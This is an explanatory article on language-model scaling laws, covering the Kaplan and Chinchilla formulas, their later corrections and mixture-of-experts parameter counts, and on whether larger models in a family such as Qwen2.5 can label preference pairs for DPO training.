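# Scaling laws for language models and the use of model families as training data

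## Model size, loss, model families and preference data

Scaling laws for language models are formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computation used to train it. Researchers obtain them by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The curves are regular enough that developers use them to plan expensive training runs.

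Developers also use these trends to make training data. They now train many new models partly on text that older models wrote, and they often release models in families that range from small to large. If larger models answer better, developers can use the large model's answer as the good example and the small model's answer as the bad one, without ranking the answers separately. This only works if models that predict text better also give better answers, and if training on these pairs improves the new model.

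### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this using its parameters, which are adjustable weights. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters (N), so a "7B" model has about seven billion. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts each weight slightly, so that the model would have given that token a higher probability.

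Loss is the average error in these predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Doing this for every token in a text of T tokens and averaging gives the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity:

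$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token. At a probability of 0.25 the loss is 1.39, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. Each halving of the probability adds another 0.69. Because loss is logarithmic, small differences are easy to underrate. A drop of 0.1 in average loss means that the probability of the right token has risen by about 10%, as a geometric average across all tokens.

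The text used to measure loss has to be new to the model, since a model can score well on familiar text by memorising it. A typical example is OpenAI's measurements of 13 of its models on one fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) use in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It is equally important to keep the text fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that different datasets and different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) yield different scores, which makes losses hard to compare between developers. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token can rise even though the model is no worse. The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and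 GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that its published curve may not correct for the change.

Compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training, is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a 72-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training a half-billion-parameter model on the same text takes 1/144 as much. Scaling formulas describe how loss falls as parameters, tokens and compute grow.

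### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well produce more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. It includes training the model to imitate good answers, training it on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score higher.

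In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the varied techniques in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from the predictor itself. This is an argument for treating loss as the central measure of progress. In Raschka's similar account, pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it.

Loss therefore measures only part of what a user experiences. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That later training can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127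 and 149, respectively, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

### Model families

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and most of a training recipe. The developer releases each version of a family in several sizes, and newer versions follow. Researchers in this area most readily use Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because its weights are open and it comes in many sizes. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes seven open sizes from 0.5B to 72B, each available as a base model and as a post-trained, instruction-tuned model. The base models scored as follows on MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many school and university subjects), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options, so guessing scores about 25).

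| Qwen2.5 base model | MMLU | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 47.5 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| 1.5B | 60.9 | 35.0 | 24.2 |
| 3B | 65.6 | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| 7B | 74.2 | 49.8 | 36.4 |
| 14B | 79.7 | 55.6 | 32.8 |
| 32B | 83.3 | 57.7 | 48.0 |
| 72B | 86.1 | 62.1 | 45.9 |

On MMLU and MATH, scores rise with every increase in model size, but the gains shrink. Going from 0.5B to 1.5B adds 13.4 points on MMLU, while going from 32B to 72B adds 2.8. On GPQA, the three smallest models all score close to chance, the 14B model scores below the 7B, and the 72B scores below the 32B. So even in a family that people choose for its tidiness, the larger model does better for most neighbouring pairs on most tests, but not all.

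Successive versions of a model family differ in more ways than the sizes within one version do. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the pretraining data grew from 7 to 18 trillion tokens, with more emphasis on knowledge, code and mathematics, and the Qwen team also reworked post-training. The 7B model's MMLU score rose from 70.3 to 74.2.

Models of different sizes within one version also don't always share the same training recipe. According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the 0.5B model was trained on a more loosely filtered 12-trillion-token dataset, while the other dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) were trained on a 7-trillion-token dataset because the developers saw no significant improvement from the larger one. Differences between Qwen2-0.5B and the larger dense models can therefore reflect training data as well as size.

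Developers already use model families to produce training data for later models in the same family. The Qwen Team used Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a related math model to write synthetic pretraining text for Qwen2.5, and used Qwen2 models to filter the rest. Other developers use these families too. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a set of Portuguese models for which Qwen2.5 models at 7B, 14B and 32B generated 11.2 million examples, or 9.3 billion tokens. The 32B model wrote about 70% of those tokens. The project mixed the sizes to balance the quality of the text against the cost of producing it, which makes sense only if quality rises with size.

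### Training on answers and on comparisons

The simplest way to use another model's answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with an answer to each and trains the model to imitate those answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The model that supplied the answers is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student. Qwen2.5 went through SFT on more than a million examples. SFT is limited because it moves the student towards the given answers even when they are no better than its own.

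A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). If the prompt asks for the number of days in a leap year, "366" might be the chosen answer and "365" the rejected one. Collecting these comparisons doesn't require anyone to write an exemplary answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves.

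Developers first used such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the pairs, where x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, r is the score and σ is the logistic function. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, so a difference of 0 becomes 0.5 and a difference of 1 becomes 0.73. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Without the penalty, the model could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

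Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the same goal, high reward minus the penalty for drift. That problem has an exact solution, in which the ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the solution expresses the reward of an answer through how much more probable the ideal model makes it than the starting model did. One awkward term is left over, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the two answers in a pair share a prompt. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss gives direct preference optimization (DPO). Its building block is the shift s(y), the change in an answer's log-probability since DPO began:

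$$s(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss compares the shifts of the two answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

- π_θ is the model in training, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that it would write the whole answer y to the prompt x.
- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before DPO began.
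- s(y_w) measures how far training has raised the chosen answer's probability above the reference level, and s(y_l) measures the same for the rejected answer.
- β sets how strongly the method holds the student to the reference. With a larger β, a smaller shift in probability is enough to satisfy the loss.
- σ and the logarithm turn the difference into a penalty that shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead, and 𝔼 averages over all pairs.

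At the start, the student and the reference are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of "366" by 2 and lowers that of "365" by 3, the number inside σ becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of "366" had fallen by 1 and that of "365" by 6, because with β fixed, the loss depends only on the difference between the two shifts.

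The DPO formula also contains no term for how good either answer is or who labelled the pair. Qwen2.5's DPO stage used about 150,000 pairs, in which the chosen answers were those from the fine-tuned model that passed quality checks and the rejected answers were those that failed. The checks drew on methods such as running code and matching known solutions, with both human and automated review. A size-based label replaces these checks with the rule that the larger model's answer is chosen, without anyone reading either answer. DPO treats that label the same way as an expert's. Wrong labels can also affect training more than correct ones, because a pair changes the weights most when the student's implied ranking disagrees with the label. For example, if the small model correctly wrote "366" and the large one wrote "365", a student that already favours "366" is pushed toward "365" more strongly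 than a correct label would push it toward "366".

### From a larger model to a better-trained one

The case for labelling by size, or for picking the largest available teacher, has four links:

1. More parameters give lower loss.
2. Lower loss gives more capability.
3. A more capable model gives better answers.
4. Training on those answers, or on the contrast between them and worse ones, gives a better model.

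Each link can hold on average and still fail in a particular case. The first, from size to loss, assumes comparable training data, which the Qwen2 models did not quite have. For the second, from loss to capability, GPT-4o and o3 show that capability can change a lot while loss stays the same, so a ranking by loss can miss what post-training added. The third assumes that benchmark averages carry over to single prompts. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) pairs answers from Qwen2.5 3B with answers from the 1.5B model and always prefers the 3B answer, a rule it calls noisy because the smaller model will sometimes do better. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) ranks answers by the size of the model and the quality of its prompt, and calls its own assumptions "often wrong".

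The fourth link combines two claims. Imitation needs answers that are good in absolute terms, or at least good relative to the student, which is what Geng and colleagues mean when they cite the common wisdom that "strong data builds strong models". Learning from a contrast might need only a quality gap, the average difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers, so a pair of poor answers may still be useful if one is better than the other.

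Developers have good reason to want the chain to hold, because the alternatives take money and time. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, used 13,000 human demonstrations and 33,000 human comparisons, according to Kim and colleagues. Human judgments are also noisy. When Kim and colleagues had three workers compare answers from rival models, the workers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Paying a strong model to judge is cheaper, but the bill can still be large. Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe, started from 271,000 prompts and used GPT-4o to score the answers, which Geng and colleagues estimate cost about $10,000. Their own recipe drops the judge and bases the labels on the parameter counts in the models' names, which is free. It also generates the chosen answers with a 3B model instead of models as large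 as 72B, which cuts the compute for writing the data to about 6% of the original.

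## How loss falls as parameters and data grow

The link from parameters to loss has the most evidence of the four. Researchers have trained well over a thousand models to measure it, and larger models predict text better when everything else stays the same. Researchers took longer to work out how much more text a larger model needs. For about two years, developers trained their largest models on too little text, and some of those models performed worse than much smaller ones.

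### The 2020 power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When a model had plenty of text and trained until its loss had almost stopped falling, the loss depended on size as follows:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

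Loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, so multiplying that number by a given factor changes the loss by a fixed ratio, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. The constant N_c depends on the tokenizer and has no fundamental meaning. The team found similar laws for the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute.

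The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with a similar number of parameters. Loss on books, Wikipedia and other text from outside the training set fell in parallel with loss on the web pages. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to "always perform better than smaller models", because they optimised all their models in the same way and stopped each run once its test loss no longer improved. Optimising every model in the same way is much harder across years of commercial releases than in a single experiment.

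Developers usually know their compute budget in advance, so they have to choose between training a large model on little text and training a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, yet each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

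### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the trade-off again at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the results with a formula that treats size and data separately:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

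Here D is the number of training tokens, and the fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the penalty for having read a limited amount of text.

The 2020 law has no constant term E, so it implies that loss falls towards zero as parameters and data grow. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" notes that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

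The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed budget. Because compute is about 6ND, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to cut the training text by about 1%. The best split is the point at which this swap stops helping:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Gopher was far from this point. It had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a parameter penalty of 0.052 and a data penalty of 0.251. Multiplying each by its exponent gives 0.018 and 0.070 for the two sides, so 1% more text would have lowered Gopher's loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters.

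Hoffmann and colleagues did not rely on the formula alone. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size for four different durations and then, at 1,500 levels of compute, looked up which run had the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each one. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text, so the losses at each budget form a valley. They fitted a parabola to find the bottom. The best size grew as C^0.49.
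- **Fitting the formula.** They fitted the five constants to the final losses of all these runs and solved for the best split. The best size grew as C^0.46.

An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant. In the training-curve estimates, that ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, for example 20 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 205 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Gopher on 1.1.

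To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher had. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, but it had lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and did better on most benchmarks. The researchers warn that some of the advantage in loss could come from leakage, since Chinchilla's training set was four times as large and so more likely to include the test passages.

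### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 study used one long schedule for every model, so its loss readings from early in a run came from models whose learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so short training looked less effective than it is.

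Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected one feature of the set-up at a time. The table shows the exponent a in N ∝ C^a after each step, on two datasets. The starting values are above 0.73 because the 2020 team first measured an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to allow for batch size (the amount of text in each training step).

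| Set-up, each row adding to the one above | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Learning-rate decay mattered little, and the final set-up agrees with Chinchilla without it. The last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, mattered more. Leaving it out of the count understates compute by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. In the 2020 study, warmup, the opening stretch of a run in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That is longer than some of the small models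 should have trained in total, so they needed extra text to get past it. This inflated the best amount of text at small budgets and made it seem to grow slowly as budgets rose.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. The 2020 study had left out embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but it can be half of the total in a model of about ten million. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes studied in 2020, left out the embeddings, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. In both explanations, the errors are concentrated in the smallest models,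 so a straight line fitted through those models had the wrong slope for models hundreds of times larger.

### What the refit corrected

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the Chinchilla paper's published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, not 20. That ratio contradicts both the paper's other two methods and the Chinchilla model itself. To find out why, they recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01.

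Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes. First, the original team averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the values so small that the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. The original team confirmed this. Because the fit stopped early, the range reported for the third method's exponent was also too narrow, at only 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. Second, the original team rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

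| Constant | Published in 2022 | Refit in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

With the refit constants, the optimal model for Gopher's compute budget has about 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.3 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla. The corrected formula therefore agrees with the paper's advice, which the original formula contradicted. The refit changed the floor and the data penalty considerably but left the parameter penalty nearly the same, so the predicted difference in loss between two model sizes trained on the same amount of data barely changes.

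*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the parameter counts listed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the same layer sizes. Repeating the fit with three versions of the counts kept the best ratio of tokens to parameters near 20 each time. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model, or subtracting a fixed number, changed the fit more, with α ranging from 0.20 to 0.48. This is because a fixed number is a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a large one, as with the embeddings that the 2020 study left out.

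### Three comparisons

The formula predicts when the larger of two models will have the lower loss. The table below uses the published constants, except in the last column, which uses the refitted ones.

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280B | 300B | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70B | 1.4T | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
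| 7B | 1.4T | 0.183 | 0.163 | 2.04 | 2.07 |

Gopher, with 280B parameters, has a smaller parameter penalty than Chinchilla, but it was trained on so few tokens that its total loss is higher, 1.99 against 1.94. Always choosing the larger model would therefore be a mistake here. Gopher would have needed about 750 billion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, two and a half times as many as it was trained on.

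The 7B and 70B models were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, so they have the same data penalty and their losses differ only because of size. The 70B model's loss is 0.10 lower. Size-based labels assume that models have equal training data, as these two do.

The advantage of a larger model depends on where the two sizes sit on the curve. At equal data, going from 0.5B to 1.5B parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.14, while going from 32B to 72B lowers it by only 0.03. As a geometric average, the 1.5B model gives the right token about 15% more probability than the 0.5B model, and the 72B model gives it about 3% more than the 32B. The refit gives the same two gaps in loss after rounding. These sizes match four of the Qwen2.5 models, but the numbers are only illustrative. The constants come from one dataset, one tokenizer and one network design, so there is no reason to expect Qwen's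 losses to match the predictions.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their losses varied by about 0.02 between runs that differed only in their random starting point, nearly as much as the predicted gap between the 32B and 72B models. They also found a 3% difference between network shapes, which at a loss of 2 would be about 0.06, twice the predicted gap. A modest change in design could therefore reverse the order of the two largest models, but it would take a much bigger change to put a 0.5B model ahead of a 1.5B model.

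"Larger is better" is therefore a safe rule for loss only when both models were trained on the same data, with the same recipe and on enough tokens. The data must match in quality as well as amount. Qwen2-0.5B doesn't meet this condition, because its dataset is larger but more loosely filtered. The Chinchilla formula doesn't capture the need for enough tokens, because it predicts a lower loss for the larger model at any fixed D. In practice, a large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset begins to memorise it, and its loss on new text stops improving. By the 2020 estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 23 billion distinct tokens to keep this effect small.

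### Training small models past the optimum

Few developers now stop at 20 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 7B, or about 290 per parameter, and 6 trillion for Gemma 7B, or about 860. Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens amount to 250 per parameter for the 72B model and 36,000 for the 0.5B model.

Researchers call training on more than 20 tokens per parameter overtraining, although the extra text keeps lowering the model's loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Producing a token takes roughly 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, so a 7B model needs about a tenth as much compute per token as a 70B one. A popular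 model can produce far more tokens in use than it read in training.

Suppose a developer spends Chinchilla's training budget on a 7B model and 14 trillion tokens. The published constants predict a loss of 1.96, only 0.02 worse than Chinchilla's, from a model that costs a tenth as much to run. The smaller model has a greater advantage if users sample many answers to each question and keep the best, because it can make more attempts for the same money. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* makes this argument and offers a method for choosing how far to overtrain when the budget includes the cost of sampling.

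Overtraining has mixed effects on labelling models by size. If a developer trains every size in a family on the same very large dataset, the data penalty is small and identical for all of them, and size alone decides the predicted order. But comparisons between families or generations become less reliable. With the published constants, the predicted loss is 1.96 for the 7B model trained on 14 trillion tokens and 1.99 for Gopher, which is forty times larger. With the refit constants, the losses are 2.03 and 2.00, so Gopher is better. The order changes even though the two fits use much the same experiments, because both extrapolate to a ratio of tokens to parameters far beyond most of those runs.

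### Where the formula loses accuracy

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the Chinchilla formula is less accurate at lopsided ratios of parameters to data. It compared the formula with two large grids of training runs, one of 404 models and one of 134. The formula did well in the middle of each grid, but its errors grew to several percent towards the corners, where a model was very large or very small for its data. At a loss of 2, an error of 2% is 0.04, which is more than the predicted gap between 32B and 72B models.

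The reason is that the formula simply adds the two penalties, so the benefit of extra text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues found that it is larger for the large one. They added a single exponent, k, that lets the two penalties interact:

$$L = E + \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula again. Letting k vary cut the prediction error by roughly half or more for runs with larger models or more data than the fit had included. For runs that exceeded the fitted range in both model size and data, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on the paper's own grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other grid. Predicted loss still falls whenever N or D rises, so the larger of two models trained on equal data is still predicted to have the lower loss.

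The choice of training runs also affects the fit. If a team trains all its models at 20 tokens per parameter, parameters and tokens always rise together, and the team can't tell which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs with a fixed ratio and tested them at other ratios. The Chinchilla formula had a mean R² of 0.78 and the 2020 formula 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Developers who overtrain small models need predictions at such ratios. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces systematic biases in the fixed-budget method's parabolas to loss curves with unequal sides and to model sizes that are not centred on the minimum.

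Predictions far beyond the measured range are even less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted the formula to each by the usual method. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 in the most favourable case and 146 in the least. Part of this spread arose because the usual method missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. But better fitting does not always remove the spread. On a synthetic dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

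This is a serious problem for a laboratory planning a training run hundreds of times larger than any it has done. It matters much less to someone who wants to know whether a 3B model predicts text better than a 1.5B model from the same family, because both models exist and their losses can be measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems, and the record of failed extrapolations supports that description.

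### Why loss follows a power law

Researchers don't yet agree on what produces the power law. If they knew, they could say whether constants from one model family should apply to another. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the cause unclear, and the proposed explanations fall into two groups.

The more established view is that the cause lies in the data. Language is full of power laws. Word frequencies, for example, fall off in a regular way from a few very common words to a great many rare ones. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) sets out the usual argument. If predicting text requires many separate skills whose importance falls off as a power law, and a model learns the most useful skills first, then each increase in size adds skills that matter less than the previous ones, and the total loss from the missing skills also follows a power law.

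In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent for data from two statistics of the text, with no free parameters. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and the second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The prediction closely matched the results from models they trained on TinyStories (simple children's stories) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). It applies to models limited by data and does not cover the exponent for model size.

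The other camp attributes the fall in loss to properties of the network. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that a model represents many more features of language than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap. In a small test model, the interference from this overlap was inversely proportional to the network's width for a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of open models showed the same pattern. If a network keeps its proportions as it is enlarged, its parameter count N grows as the cube of its width, so a loss proportional to 1/width falls as N^(−1/3). This is close to the Chinchilla exponent, measured at α = 0.34.

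*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents are fixed and that changes in data or architecture alter only the coefficients. It gives an exponent of 1/3 for incomplete training, which it attributes to the difficulty of producing sharply peaked probabilities with softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. This exponent falls between the published value of β, 0.28, and the refitted value, 0.37.

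If the training data determines the exponents, a family trained mostly on code could gain from size at a different rate from one trained on web pages, and the gaps of 0.14 and 0.03 could change considerably. If the exponents are fixed, the gaps could still grow or shrink, but their ratio would stay about the same. Neither view gives a reason to expect a larger model trained equally well on the same text to do worse.

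Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, observed that loss falls quickly early in training, then abruptly begins to fall more slowly. They attribute the slowdown to conflict between examples, where a weight change that improves the prediction of some text worsens the prediction of other text. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it.

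### Models with two parameter counts

The discussion so far treats a model's size as a single number, which is accurate for dense models. A mixture-of-experts model needs two numbers, because it replaces part of each layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count, the number of parameters used for each token, determines how much computation each token takes. The name Qwen3-235B-A22B gives both counts, 235 billion total and 22 billion active.

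Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, write the two counts, without embeddings, as

$$N_{\text{total}} \approx l d^2\left(4 + \frac{3 n_{\text{exp}}}{g}\right), \qquad N_{\text{active}} \approx l d^2\left(4 + \frac{3 n_{\text{topk}}}{g}\right)$$

where l is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, n_exp is the number of experts in a layer, n_topk is the number the router picks, and g is the network's width divided by an expert's width. With 128 experts, 8 of them active, and g = 4, the brackets come to 100 and 10, so the model has ten times as many parameters in total as it uses on each token.

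Liew and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens to test whether total or active parameters better predict loss. Total parameters alone explained 92.6% of the variation in the logarithm of loss, compared with 64.1% for active parameters. But models with similar total parameters still had noticeably different losses, and adding the ratio of all experts to active experts as a second predictor raised the explained variation to 98.3%. In their fitted law, doubling total parameters lowers loss by about 3.5% if the numbers of experts and active experts stay fixed. Doubling the number of active experts while total parameters stay fixed lowers it by about 1.2%.

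Other work gives active parameters a larger role. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives a theoretical upper bound on error in which the active parameter count replaces the N used for a dense model. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't contradict the measurements, but it doesn't explain them either. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) treats total parameters, active parameters and training tokens as separate variables, which seems the safer choice while the evidence comes mostly from small models.

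A developer who labels answers by model size has to decide whether to count total or active parameters before pairing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. Qwen3-235B-A22B has about seven times as many total parameters as a dense 32B model but about a third fewer active ones, so the choice of count determines which model's answer is labeled "chosen".

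## How well loss predicts benchmark performance

The Chinchilla formula and similar formulas predict a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts the next token. A size-based label depends on the quality of a model's answers, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark scores tend to rise as loss falls, though the rate varies by test. Some scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes before rising, and on a few tests larger models do worse.

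### From compute to loss to accuracy

Researchers usually forecast a benchmark score in two steps. They first fit loss to training compute C, in a form that *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives as

$$L \approx \alpha\, C^{-\beta} + \gamma$$

where γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. L is often the loss on the benchmark's own correct answers, because that follows the score more closely than loss on general text. An S-shaped (logistic) curve then turns loss into accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, write it as

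$$\text{Acc} = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

- b is the floor, the score a model gets by guessing.
- a is the height of the climb from the floor to the ceiling.
- L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway up.
- k sets the steepness, and is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

A developer can forecast a large model's benchmark score by fitting two curves to small models. The first predicts the large model's loss, and the second converts that loss to a score. Meta used this method to forecast Llama 3's scores on multiple-choice benchmarks.

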